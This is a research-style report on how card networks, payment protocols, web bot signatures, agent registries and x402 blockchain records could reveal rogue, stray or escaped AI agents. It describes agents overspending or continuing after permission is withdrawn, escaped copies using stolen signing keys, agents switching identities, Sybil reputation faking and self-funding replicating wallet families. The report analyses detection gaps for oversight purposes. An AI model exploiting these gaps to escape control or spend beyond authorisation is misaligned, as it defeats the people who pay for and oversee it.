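The company must enrol first, giving Visa its legal name, website, city, country and a contact address, along with either a tax or business number or the details of its account with a bank that processes card sales. It also joins Visa's agent registry, so that Visa can check its agents' signatures under the Trusted Agent Protocol. Visa must approve the company before it moves from test data to a certification stage, and again before it handles real payments. A smaller company can enrol through an intermediary, which submits the company's details and identifies their relationship in every later API call.

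These details identify a business but not an AI model or a single running copy of an agent. Visa could therefore know which company's agent made a purchase, but not which of that company's thousands of agent sessions had gone wrong. The company would need its own logs to identify the session.

The cardholder then adds a card in the agent's app. Visa replaces the card number with an agentic token, and the issuing bank can ask for further proof, such as a code sent by text message, approval in the banking app or a phone call. Finally, the cardholder sets up a passkey, a key kept on their device that they unlock with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. If this step fails, the agent can't receive purchase instructions from that person unless Visa has approved an exception for the company. Basis Theory's *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, a guide from a company that connects developers to the card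 networks, describes the same checks, plus a passkey approval for each new purchase instruction.

A purchase begins with an instruction to the agent. One sample instruction in Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) asks for men's black running shoes in size 10.5, with good ratings, for no more than $150. According to Juspay, a payment processor that supports Visa's program, the user chooses a card and confirms with a passkey before the instruction takes effect. The agent can then request payment credentials for a particular merchant and amount.

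Visa compares that request with the user's instruction, and later with the merchant's charge. If the agent obtained credentials for $140 at a shoe shop and a $400 charge arrived from an electronics shop, Visa could detect the mismatch. Cybersource's *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* describes an additional last step, in which the agent reports the result of the purchase. A rogue agent's report would deserve little trust, but Visa could compare it with the merchant's charge.

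These comparisons depend on matching names and numbers from different systems. A shop may appear under one name on its website and another in its bank's message, so some apparent mismatches could be clerical. Visa's overview of the program, which describes a product still in development, lists a reliable way to link the two names as a requirement.

### Mastercard's agentic tokens and Stripe's shared payment token

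Mastercard gives each agent it verifies a unique identity, according to *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025). The agent then pays with agentic tokens, which let every party to the payment recognise that an agent is involved.

What a merchant learns depends on how much integration work it has done. A small shop can keep its usual checkout page. The agent fills in the card form with a code that looks like ordinary card details, and the shop's web infrastructure firm checks the agent's identity. A merchant that connects its systems more closely can also receive the contents of the cart, the spending limit, how long the permission lasts, and whether the agent was assisting the shopper or acting alone. A merchant that receives this extra data could more easily notice an agent acting outside its instructions.

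The cardholder can also limit the token. A guide to the program by Eco, a payments company, lists a maximum for each purchase, a monthly cap, permitted types of merchant and an expiry date. The agent can buy freely within those limits. The cardholder can withdraw permission in their bank's app, after which the next payment fails. Repeated attempts after that would be a fairly good sign of a rogue agent, though they could also come from a forgotten subscription.

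When it launched Agent Pay, Mastercard promised card-issuing banks better visibility of agent payments. AI CERTs, a training company, describes an Australian pilot in January 2026 in which one agent bought cinema tickets and another booked accommodation. It reports that banks and the merchant could see a marker for the agentic token. It also quotes Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, as telling investors in October 2025 that the network had carried its first agentic transaction that quarter. According to Eco, Agent Pay was available to all American Mastercard holders by November 2025. None of these reports gives the number or value of payments that agents have made.

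Stripe's shared payment token, used for purchases inside ChatGPT, is part of the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Each token is valid for only one merchant and cart total, and users at launch confirmed each step, so the token corresponded to an order that a person had just approved. AP2 works similarly when the user is present. This gives a rogue agent less opportunity to misbehave than a standing permission does. Payment records would also show less misbehaviour, because most of it would appear on the user's screen before any payment.

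### Compared with an ordinary card payment

In an ordinary online purchase, the merchant sees the shopper's IP address and browser, and often how they move around the site. Fraud filters use these details to spot stolen cards. The bank adds what it knows about the account and its usual spending. When an agent pays, most of these parties see different information.

| Party | What it gains when a registered agent pays | What it may lose |
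|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The agent's verified identity and, with closer integration, the user's limits | The shopper's own device details and behaviour on the site |
| Merchant's payment processor | A token marked as an agent's and, under AP2, the payment mandate | Device details that the merchant used to pass on |
| Card network | The enrolled company behind the agent and, in Visa's program, the user's instruction | Little, since the network still receives the charge |
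| Issuing bank | A sign that an agent took part and possibly the payment mandate | Evidence that the cardholder was there at checkout |

Visa's program still collects some device details. When a cardholder approves something with a passkey, it collects the device's IP address, browser, language, screen size and time zone. Juspay's *VIC Enroll Card* also lists the customer's email address and the make of the device among the data sent when a card joins the program. So the agent provider and Visa receive information about the human that the merchant would once have seen.

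The information is also collected before the purchase. AP2 has an optional field for risk signals, which the approval screen collects when the user signs the mandate. For the gold sneakers, those signals could be up to an hour old at the time of purchase. One of AP2's sample permissions allows 12 monthly payments, so the last payment could come about 11 months after the signals were collected from the user's device. The signals would not show anything that went wrong with the agent after approval.

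Merchants used to be suspicious of visitors who filled in a checkout form in a fraction of a second, at four in the morning, without looking at any pictures. An approved agent may shop the same way, so merchants can no longer learn much from machine-like behaviour. They will need to rely more on whether the agent is registered and whether the purchase fits its instructions.

### What would a rogue agent look like in these records?

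A rogue agent is easiest to notice when it tries to exceed limits its principal has signed. Under the first version of AP2, the main evidence that a user did not approve a purchase is the difference between the intent mandate and the actual order. The florist's signed mandate could therefore show whether she had approved the purchase, which her bank statement could not.

Mandates could also help a bank sort complaints. If the florist said she had never bought the sneakers, a valid mandate for them would suggest that she had forgotten or was trying to get a refund. An order outside the mandate's limits would suggest that the agent made a mistake and someone else's check failed. If there was no mandate, the bank would have to conduct an ordinary fraud investigation. These cases would include both human thieves and stray agents that typed her card number into an ordinary checkout form.

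To use a stolen card in these programs, a thief has to pass the issuing bank's checks and set up a passkey, which leaves details of a new device. But if someone takes over an account that is already set up, the resulting mandates may carry valid signatures. For this case, AP2 directs investigators to the sign-in data from the session and from the moment of signing. Cardholders can also help, since an unexpected bill gives them a reason to complain.

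Other agents would be much harder to recognise. Suppose the hobbyist enrolled a personal card for the poem-selling agent and then stopped paying attention. The records would show a verified cardholder and an approved agent, but not that the agent was unsupervised. Once its permissions ran out, though, the agent would need the hobbyist's fingerprint to continue. Visa's program authenticates the user whenever they give a purchase instruction, and AP2 advises that open mandates should expire as soon as the task allows.

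An escaped copy of an AI model has no legal name, tax number, bank account or fingerprint, so it could not honestly enrol as an agent provider or a cardholder. If it paid by card, it would have to use the identity of a real person or firm, and the records would name that person or firm as its principal. A search of a card network's files for agents with no cardholder would therefore find none, however many were running, though the records could still expose the misuse of someone's account.

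AP2 can also authorize a payment that settles through x402. Such a payment may not involve a bank that has checked the user's identity, and the mandate would then identify a responsible person only if someone trustworthy had vouched for its signing key.

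## What does an agent's identity credential prove?

Mandates and the signatures that agents use to identify themselves to websites are only as trustworthy as the keys used for signing. A key's owner signs with a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the message. An identity system has to collect further evidence to link the signer to a responsible person or firm, and some systems collect none.

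### How an agent signs a web request

Websites have long recognised bots by their internet address and user-agent string, the name a program gives for itself in each request. Anyone can copy that string. Internet addresses are harder to fake, but many agents run on rented cloud machines, where the address belongs to the cloud company and little ties it to the renter.

Web Bot Auth adds a signature that the site can check. Meunier (2025) announced the first drafts in May 2025, and *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the version of 1 September 2026. It is still a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Meunier and Major, from Cloudflare and Google, intend the draft to become a standard.

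When the florist's agent looks through a shop's vases, its software attaches three headers, which are lines of information sent with a web request. `Signature-Agent` gives the web address where the agent's provider publishes its public keys. `Signature-Input` lists what the agent signed and on what terms, and `Signature` holds the signature. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* gives a sample request for Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which builds on Web Bot Auth. The times and covered fields in this table come from that sample.

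| Part of `Signature-Input` | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Covered fields | The shop's domain name and the page's path | Ties the signature to one page of one site |
| `created` | 1 January 2025, 00:00 UTC | When the signature starts to count |
| `expires` | One hour later | When it stops |
| `keyid` | A short code for the public key | Which key to check it with |
| `nonce` | A long random string | Stops anyone using the signature twice |
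| `tag` | `agent-browser-auth` or `agent-payer-auth` | Whether the agent is browsing or paying |

Visa and Mastercard added the two tags in the last row. A shop could use them to let an agent read the catalog freely and be stricter when it tries to pay. Web Bot Auth itself uses only the tag `web-bot-auth`, and the draft allows a site to discard signatures with any other tag. A shop that supported only Web Bot Auth might therefore treat a Visa-approved agent as unsigned.

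The protection a signature gives depends on which fields it covers. Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign little more than the site's name and the address of the agent's keys. Such a signature is valid for any page or action on that site until it expires, so someone who captured one request could reuse its signature there. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours and suggest signing the path too. Visa and Mastercard also require the nonce, which the general draft leaves optional.

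None of the standard fields covers the body of a request, where an order's details would normally be. An agent can also sign a digest of the body, but Web Bot Auth does not require it. A valid signature may therefore prove that the florist's agent contacted the vase shop without proving what it ordered. The card networks use further signatures for this. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* mentions separate signatures for recognising the customer and for payment, and Mastercard tells merchants to check that the payment data's signature, nonce and hash all match.

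### Who checks the signature, and who could log it?

A shop can check signatures on its own server or leave the job to the web infrastructure firm in front of it. For Visa's and Mastercard's protocols, Cloudflare goes through seven steps:

1. It confirms that the signature headers are there.
2. It reads the `keyid` and fetches the key from a public directory, unless it already has a copy.
3. It confirms that the current time falls between `created` and `expires`.
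4. It looks for the nonce among those it has seen recently, and rejects a repeat.
5. It checks that the tag is the one for browsing or the one for paying.
6. It rebuilds, from the request, the exact text that the agent should have signed.
7. It uses the public key to check the signature against that text.

None of these steps checks the agent's behavior. If all seven succeed, the shop can let the agent past its bot filters. Cloudflare plans a ready-made rule that does this for every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard.

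The shop can log the provider's web address with each visit, much as it logs internet addresses today, and use that web address to limit or block the agent. Cloudflare has to remember recent nonces to do the fourth step, and it could record the rest of each request too. Because it checks signatures for many shops, it could also notice if one provider's agents began behaving strangely at all of them. Lohe and Allen don't say how long Cloudflare keeps any of this data.

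Visa and Mastercard each host a directory of their registered agents' keys. Visa, for example, would learn almost nothing from key lookups about which shops the florist's agent browses, because once Cloudflare has a copy of a key, it can check later visits without contacting the directory. Visa would learn more when the agent pays.

Web Bot Auth gives sites no way to share their opinions of an agent with each other, so a shop that suspects one would have to write to the agent's provider or to the card network. The log entry could also name the wrong company if the shop's software checked keys incorrectly. Meunier and Major require sites to look up each key together with the address that publishes it. If a site looked up the key alone, an agent with a genuine key could put another provider's address on its request, and that provider would have no way to find out.

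### Who may register?

Anyone who controls a web address can take part in Web Bot Auth. They publish a public key there, and a site that receives a signed request confirms that the address provides that key. No company approves the agent beforehand. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes adding a file that gives the agent's identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect from it. But the agent's operator writes that file, so a site can't tell from the file alone whether the entries are true.

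Visa's protocol uses similar signatures but is much stricter about which agents it admits. According to Digital Transactions, trusted agents are those that have joined through Visa Intelligent Commerce, which includes business checks. VentureBeat reports that merchants, or infrastructure firms working for them, check signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents. A valid signature can therefore be traced to a company that Visa has approved.

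KYAPay combines identity and payment permission in a single signed token. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that promotes portable digital identities, gives the example of an agent booking flights, a hotel and a rental car for a weekend trip. The agent would normally need an account with each company. With KYAPay, it shows all three a token that contains a verified identity, a payment authorization, and limits on amount, time and merchants. A hotel that kept the token would know whom the agent claimed to act for and what it was allowed to spend. The developers have demonstrated a prototype with Visa Intelligent Commerce. The token's value as evidence depends on who may register and what checks make an identity "verified", but the Foundation does not explain either in its account.

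The same account describes MCP-I, which adds identity to a widely used protocol for connecting AI models to tools. MCP-I checks an agent's permission at each action and produces a signed receipt for each check. If the florist withdrew her permission and her stray agent carried on, the check could catch it at its next action.

Under ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, anyone who can pay the transaction fee may register an agent without a company's approval. The registration is a transferable token that points to a file in which the owner describes the agent and how to reach it. The blockchain confirms that the owner's key signed the registration, but not who the owner is or whether the description is true. A second registry collects feedback from the agent's clients, and a third holds the results of outside checks. All of this is public, so a researcher could study it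 without asking Visa or Cloudflare for access.

| System | Who may register an agent | Check at registration |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Anyone who controls a web address | The address publishes the key |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Companies that Visa approves | The company's business details |
| KYAPay | Unclear from the Foundation's account | An identity check of unstated kind |
| ERC-8004 | Anyone who pays the blockchain fee | The owner controls a blockchain key |

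ERC-8004 lets anyone register an agent, and its feedback system is meant to compensate for that. A wallet with two years of good feedback looks safer than a new one, but an agent can generate good feedback by registering several times and praising itself, which is called a Sybil attack. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework commissioned by the Australian government, concludes that no reputation system now in use both withstands such attacks and corrects for language models' tendency to give praise more weight than criticism.

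Reid and colleagues also cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. They treat this as some evidence of fabricated identities, which seems fair, although one person can legitimately run many agents. Either way, the number of agents registered on an open registry is a poor estimate of the number of people responsible for them.

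### What a valid signature leaves open

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature in their protocol proves that someone holding a key published at a certain address signed the covered parts of the message. It does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorized the request.

The credential also doesn't show which model is running. The provider of the florist's agent could replace the model and keep signing with the same key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) warns that an attacker could register an agent, build up a good reputation and then secretly swap the model. The paper proposes tying an agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model, a record of how it behaves, a cryptographic key, and a time-limited delegation from a human.

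The fingerprint and the behavior record might reveal a swapped model, but they would do little to reveal an escaped copy, which is the same model and might behave in much the same way. Delegation would be the most useful of the four for escaped copies, since they have nobody to renew their delegation.

A valid signature is even weaker evidence that an agent is following its user's instructions. When the florist's stray agent goes past her $200 limit, it is still running on her provider's systems and its requests still carry the provider's valid signature, so a shop checking signatures would see no change. But if the shop noticed something else, such as an unusually large order of vases, it could use the signature to identify and contact the provider, which could stop the agent.

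Anyone who steals the private key can produce signatures that pass every check. An escaped copy of a model might have its provider's key, depending on where the provider stored it. If separate software did the signing, copying the model alone would not copy the key. If the escaped copy did have the key, websites would mistake it for the provider's own agent.

If a key is stolen, the provider can remove it from its published list and add a new one. The provider's web address stays the same, so sites still recognise its honest agents. But a site that relies on an older copy of the list will keep accepting the stolen key until it fetches the list again. Reid and colleagues describe a similar difficulty for decentralized credentials, where no central party can tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Issuers therefore make credentials expire quickly, which is inconvenient for an agent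 that runs for months because it has to keep renewing them. These renewals could help an observer, because each one, like the renewal of a card permission, would be a chance to ask who is responsible for the agent.

### What researchers proposed, and what companies built

Before any of these systems existed, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one user's session and its history. The paper compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance record. Each instance would get its own ID because two sessions of the same assistant can behave quite differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them.

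Each ID would have a unique identifier and some attributes. Chan and colleagues suggest including a description of the system, its past incidents, and links to any agents that created it or that it created. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to run phone scams, and the agent starts several sub-agents through different AI companies. The telephone service records each sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, investigators follow the links in those IDs back to the original agent and its user.

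The paper describes three weaknesses in the scenario. Police could often trace the calls through internet addresses anyway, though more slowly. A scammer could choose an AI company that issues no IDs, and IDs could be lent to somebody else.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, later separated three parts of the problem:

- **Identity binding** establishes who a person or company is and links them to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary can hold the name and reveal it only when there is good reason.
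- **Certification** provides checkable claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without human review.
- **Agent IDs** identify a particular running agent and can carry the other two kinds of information.

So far, companies have mostly built identity binding, which links an agent to a person or business. Visa knows the business behind an agent, and the cardholder's bank knows the person whose money the agent spends. KYAPay also puts an identity in its token. Web Bot Auth links an agent only to a web address.

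Certification is much more limited. Visa's approval is a kind of certificate, but it doesn't give shops verified information about what the agent can do or how closely anyone supervises it. Some of that information would be hard to verify. Chan and colleagues also warn that bad certificates can be worse than none. They cite Edelman (2009), which found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were less trustworthy than websites without it. This may be because firms with something to hide wanted the seal most.

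IDs for individual instances are largely missing. Visa's enrolment details identify only the company, and Web Bot Auth has a similar gap because it expects a provider to sign its agents' requests with the provider's own keys. A shop that blocked the identity used by the florist's stray agent could therefore also block thousands of well-behaved agents. Web Bot Auth does improve on API keys in one way that mattered to Chan and colleagues, because an agent can use the same identity at every site, while an API key works for a single service.

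Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report a newer design from a workshop held in August 2026. An agent would register with a third party, which would record its principal, and would then show websites a pseudonymous identifier that works like a license plate. Most site operators would learn only that the agent has a principal. If the agent caused harm, the registry could disclose the principal's name through a legal process. Hadfield and colleagues also want IDs to track agents that split, copy themselves or merge, and to work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

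This design would be more useful for observing rogue agents than the existing systems are, because the registry would have to record a principal for every agent. But the license plate, like an enrolled card, could stay valid after the hobbyist forgets about the poem-selling agent.

### The agents that no registry sees

A registry contains only the agents that somebody enrolled. Reid and colleagues treat this as a basic limit on identity systems in open settings, where no authority can make everyone join. A company such as OpenAI can issue credentials to agents on its own platform, but an agent that a person runs on their own machine has no comparable issuer. Companies have no incentive to vouch for agents they don't control. Chan and colleagues left this case for future work in 2024.

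Self-hosted agents are not rare. OpenClaw, free software for running a personal agent, came out in January 2026 and quickly became the fastest-growing project on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Reid and colleagues. People have used it to check in for flights and deal with customer service systems. Most of these agents presumably have an attentive principal, but a card network's registry would not list them unless someone enrolled them.

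A self-hosted agent can sign its requests under Web Bot Auth without an issuer, provided somebody gives it a web address, but it then has no trusted party to confirm who is responsible for it. A released agent could sign every request for years and become familiar to many sites without any of them knowing that its owner had left. An agent can also abandon its web address and start again under another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

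Both Reid and colleagues and Chan and colleagues mention Let's Encrypt as a model. It is a free, automated service that issues the certificates behind secure web connections, and it helped make those connections nearly universal. A similar service for agents could issue certificates to many self-hosted ones. But a Let's Encrypt certificate shows only that someone controls a domain name, not that they are honest or even human. If agent certificates were as easy to get, an agent with no principal could get one too. If the issuer demanded identity documents, the certificate would prove more but fewer agents would have one, a tradeoff that any agent registry faces.

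There seems to be no published measure of how much agent traffic carries a valid signature. The available figures count signed and unsigned traffic together. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) puts non-human traffic at more than half of all internet traffic. Fortune (2026), citing the security firm HUMAN Security, reports that traffic from agents that click links and fill out forms grew 7,851% in a year, though crawlers that collect training data still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic. Such fast growth suggests a small starting point. Cloudflare and HUMAN Security both sell protection against bots. Cloudflare also checks signatures for its customers, so it could probably publish the share of agent traffic that carries a valid one.

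### When is a missing signature informative?

A missing signature is stronger evidence that an agent is rogue when more ordinary agents sign. Suppose 10,000 agents visit a shop in one day, ten of them are rogue, and none of the ten signs. If 20% of the ordinary agents sign, 8,002 agents arrive unsigned, and about one in 800 of those is rogue, only slightly more than the one in 1,000 among all visitors. If 99% of the ordinary agents sign, only about 110 agents arrive unsigned, and one in 11 is rogue. In general, when a share *s* of ordinary agents sign and no rogue ones do, a missing signature multiplies the odds that an agent is rogue by 1/(1 − *s*), which is 1.25 in the first case and 100 in the second.

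These numbers make the method look better than it is. They depend on the shop already being able to tell agents from people, who don't sign their requests either. They also leave out stray agents, which usually do sign because they are still running on their provider's systems.

Ordinary agents also have reasons not to identify themselves. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that its Comet browser disguised AI activity as human browsing. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to sell more advertising. Whoever is right, even a well-known company may want its agent to look like a person if shops would otherwise turn it away. Machine-like behavior doesn't show whether an agent is malicious either. PPC Land reports that in HUMAN Security's 2025 data, the rates of harmless and malicious automation differed by only half of one percent.

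At most shops today, then, a missing signature probably reveals very little about a visitor. It should reveal more at a service that only agents use. Chan and colleagues point out that such a service could require an ID from every visitor, whereas a site that also serves ordinary software can't easily do so, because ordinary programs have no IDs. Under Web Bot Auth, a site can refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature. An honest agent whose software supports signing could then sign and try again. An agent that never signed would look slightly suspicious, although it might only be running old software.

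A request that claims to come from a particular provider but lacks that provider's signature may be the most informative case. If a company announced that all its agents sign their requests, a shop could infer that an unsigned request in the company's name came from an impostor, a misconfigured program or a copy running outside the company's control. For example, an escaped copy of the travel agency's booking assistant might keep using the assistant's user-agent string after losing access to the agency's key. The shop couldn't tell which of the three had sent the request, but the agency could check whether the request was its own.

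## Can payment records show that a rogue agent is behind a wallet?

An agent that signs no web requests and appears in no registry still leaves a public record if it pays through x402 in the usual way. That record contains little more than addresses, amounts and times, and a researcher would have to use these to work out what kind of buyer is behind each wallet.

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for every x402 payment they could identify on the Base blockchain, which carries most x402 payments, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They wanted to know how much of the activity came from real customers, not to find rogue agents, but the two tasks share many difficulties.

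### Finding x402 payments on a blockchain

A blockchain entry does not record whether a payment used x402, because the 402 reply passes between the seller's server and the agent. When a facilitator submits a signed authorization like the one for the florist's rose price, the program that keeps USDC balances records an event called `AuthorizationUsed`. Other software also uses signed authorizations, so counting these events alone would overstate x402 use. Ling and colleagues found 140.3 million of them, worth $772 million. Counting all the USDC moved by the addresses that submitted the authorizations, $42.3 billion, would overstate it far more, because many of those addresses also handle unrelated trading.

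They therefore counted a payment only if it produced the event and one of 30 known facilitators had submitted it. This left 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million, from 491,587 payer wallets to 116,781 recipients. The facilitators' names came from two independently maintained lists, which agreed on 29 of the 30. A rogue agent whose sellers all used an unlisted facilitator would be missing from the data.

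Solana has no matching event, so the same researchers used a looser rule there and found at most 49.5 million payments, worth $9.0 million. They kept these separate from the Base figures.

Published totals for agent payments vary widely depending on what is counted. Levine gives three figures for the same 30 days in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. Bloomberg reported $24 million, using data from x402's own website. Blockchain data from the analytics company Allium showed about $3 million, and $1.6 million remained after an analyst removed wallets that paid themselves or passed money in circles. Levine is a partner at a crypto investment firm, which would have more reason to promote the highest number than the lowest.

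### Most payments stay among linked wallets

One person can control thousands of wallets, so Ling and colleagues first grouped wallets that seemed to belong together. They linked wallets funded by the same source if that source funded almost nobody else. They also linked batches of addresses that shared an improbable pattern of characters, which someone must have generated on purpose. They did not link wallets just because the same exchange had funded them, since an exchange pays out to thousands of unrelated customers.

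They then sorted each payment by where the money went.

| Class | What the record shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group of wallets | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal to a linked cluster | Payer and recipient belong to the same group, but the group is not completely closed | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's group, or the payer belongs to no known group | 15.02% | 29.09% |

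Nearly all of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within two seconds of each other.

The largest internal cluster centers on a recipient called lnpay. One wallet put in 10,000 USDC and sent identical sums of 40 or 50 USDC to a fleet of 337 wallets. The fleet made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's address, and 98.34% of the $415,765 received there went back to the funding wallet. In another cluster, the recipient returned money to the funding wallet 16 seconds after that wallet had topped up a payer.

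Services have an incentive to inflate their payment counts, because public rankings list x402 services by number of payments and the facilitator usually covers the network fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $355,583 in network fees, which the facilitators would pay. The longest fall in activity began on 1 January 2026, the day the largest facilitator started charging for each payment. Several of the fleets also shut down that month, so the fee may not be the only cause.

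A cluster may still have a real business behind it. The researchers make no claim about anyone's intentions, and they compare internal payments to entries in a payment company's ledger. lnpay's product page calls the service "AIsa Payment Gateway". The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments following pilots with Coinbase* (2026) reports that a company called AIsa sold social media research to a marketing agency's agent in a Mastercard pilot. If this is the same company, at least one of its customers is real. Another flagged cluster includes t54. COINTURK's *XRPL üzerinde AI ajan ödemeleri 10 milyon işlemi aştı* reports that t54's founder says the company manages risk for Mastercard's agent payment program.

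Blockchain data can therefore only place demand from independent buyers between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper limit includes everything that is not provably fictitious. The lower limit includes only the unattributed money that reached a service listed in Coinbase's Bazaar catalog. Another $12.6 million of unattributed money went to recipients the researchers could not name, which might be private services or ordinary wallets.

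Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, uses different criteria and puts the share of fraudulent x402 transactions at under 10%, down from 90%. If analysts disagree this much about which payments are fake, they would probably also disagree about which ones came from a rogue agent.

### Honest buyers are bots too

Investigators look for fake trading on exchanges using well-tested signs, such as accounts that trade day and night or always use the same amount. Ling and colleagues explain why most of these signs are useless for x402 payments. An honest x402 buyer is often an agent, so it may buy thousands of times a day without a break. If a service charges 0.001 USDC per lookup, every honest customer sends identical tiny payments. A hosted-wallet company may fund all of its customers' agents from one account, just as a cheat would fund a fleet of wallets. Unlike a trade on an exchange, a plain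 transfer has no bids or asking prices to examine.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says one strength of blockchain payments is that they can treat an agent's transactions the same as a person's. This also means investigators have no easy way to tell the two apart.

It is now normal for a wallet to start spending as soon as it receives money, though this might look suspicious. wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* reports figures from Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, on the time between a wallet's first funding and its first x402 payment. The median fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes by the third quarter of 2026. BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?* adds that Chainalysis takes this to mean that people now create wallets for particular tasks.

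Regular top-ups are common too. According to *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, a Turkish news report on the same research, 89.3% of wallets first funded in the second quarter of 2026 received more money within 30 days, up from 70.6% for those first funded in the third quarter of 2025. Chainalysis counted only wallets that had made payments on at least two different days.

The time of day may be more useful. For wallets with at least 50 payments, Ling and colleagues measured how strongly activity rose and fell over 24 hours, where 0 is perfectly even. The median was 0.79 for wallets that paid listed services and belonged to no cluster, compared with 0.12 for wallets in the linked clusters and 0.08 for those making fictitious payments. So the apparently independent buyers' payments tend to follow a person's daily schedule, even if software makes them.

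A wallet that paid real sellers evenly around the clock would be somewhat unusual. Both rogue and legitimate agents could produce this pattern. A rogue agent would have no particular reason to pay only during working hours, but the florist could also ask her agent to check rose prices every hour, including while she slept. A wallet serving people in many time zones would also pay evenly. Given one wallet that pays listed services and one from a linked cluster, the measure would rank them correctly only about 78% of the time.

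### What would a replicating population look like?

A rogue agent that earned enough money to start a second one could create a new wallet, send money to it, and leave the new agent to pay its own bills. Automaton, a project for self-funding agents, uses parent and child wallets like this. A child that earned enough could fund children of its own. After a few months, the blockchain might show a family tree of wallets, most of them paying regularly for servers and access to AI models.

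Analysts can already see some of that spending. Chainalysis separates payments for the use of AI models from payments for other services, such as code analysis, but it can do so only where it knows what the recipient sells.

But hosted-wallet companies and fake-volume schemes also use one wallet to fund many others. This table compares the patterns expected from each. The last column is a guess because nobody has yet identified the population it describes in this data.

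| | Hosted-wallet company | Fake-volume scheme | Replicating population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | The company's main account | A funder, often in identical amounts | A parent wallet |
| Where the money goes | Outside sellers of many kinds | A recipient in the same group, then back to the funder | Outside sellers, especially of servers and model access |
| Levels of funding | Usually one | One, with money going round repeatedly | Two or more, once children have children |
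| Who could explain the pattern | The company, from its customer records | Whoever controls the wallets | Possibly nobody |

Tracing where the money goes separates fake volume from the other two cases, because a fleet that exists to inflate a count gets its money back. A replicating population doesn't get back what it pays hosting companies, but a hosted-wallet company's customers don't get back what they spend either, so tracing can't tell these two apart. The classification above would count payments by both as unattributed, along with those of every independent shopper whose payments the researchers could trace no further.

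The number of funding levels might be more distinctive. A company's main account can fund each customer's wallet directly, so it needs only one level. An investigator looking for longer chains would have to trace ordinary USDC transfers as well as x402 payments, since whoever controls a wallet has no reason to use x402 to fund another one. Ling and colleagues traced such transfers only to help group wallets. A long chain would not prove that an agent is rogue either, because a supervised agent may give each of its sub-agents a budget in the same way.

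A wallet that both earns and spends through x402 would also be worth investigating. A self-supporting agent needs to do both, whereas payments on Base went almost entirely from payers to a few large recipients. Very few wallets formed chains in which one paid a second and the second paid a third. A legitimate business could show the same pattern, though. Levine describes StableEnrich, a product that gathers data from several companies and sells it through x402. If it also paid its suppliers through x402, its payment records would show the same pattern as a self-supporting agent's.

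The number of wallets is a poor guide to the number of agents, because agents might share a wallet or switch between several. Fifty copies of an agent sharing one wallet would look like a single busy customer, and one agent that changed wallets every day would look like many customers. According to COINTURK, the founder of t54 told an interviewer that agents using t54's service on another blockchain, the XRP Ledger, do not each need a wallet.

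### Fake identities and purchased reputation

A seller can fake customers by creating wallets and having them pay it, much as an agent can fake feedback on an open registry. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Circle, proposes a rating that is harder to fake and tests it on 66.1 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million. The payments come from 162,882 buyers on 16 blockchains between March and August 2026.

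Anduin starts from the sellers that a particular buyer already pays. Suppose the florist's agent has paid the rose price service $4. Another customer has paid the same service $1 and has paid $8 to a service that sells photographs of vases. That customer's purchases can count towards recommending the photographs to the florist's agent, but only with a weight of $1, the smallest of the three amounts.

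If the vase photographs are a fraud and the other customer is fake, the fraudster can move $8, or $8,000, from the fake customer to the fake seller and keep all of it except the fees, but cannot recover the $1 spent on rose prices. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fake seller's rating cannot exceed what its fake customers have spent at sellers the real buyer already uses, however many wallets the fraudster creates. The proof assumes that the fraudster does not own any of those sellers.

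The ratings were tested on 813 buyers who later tried a new seller. Under the version of the ratings that was hardest to manipulate, getting a fake seller to the top of all 813 buyers' lists would cost at least $8,259, or 20% of what those buyers had spent in total. Under a common method that recommends whatever similar customers bought, it would cost $358. The version that was hardest to manipulate put the seller the buyer chose next in first place for 22.8% of buyers.

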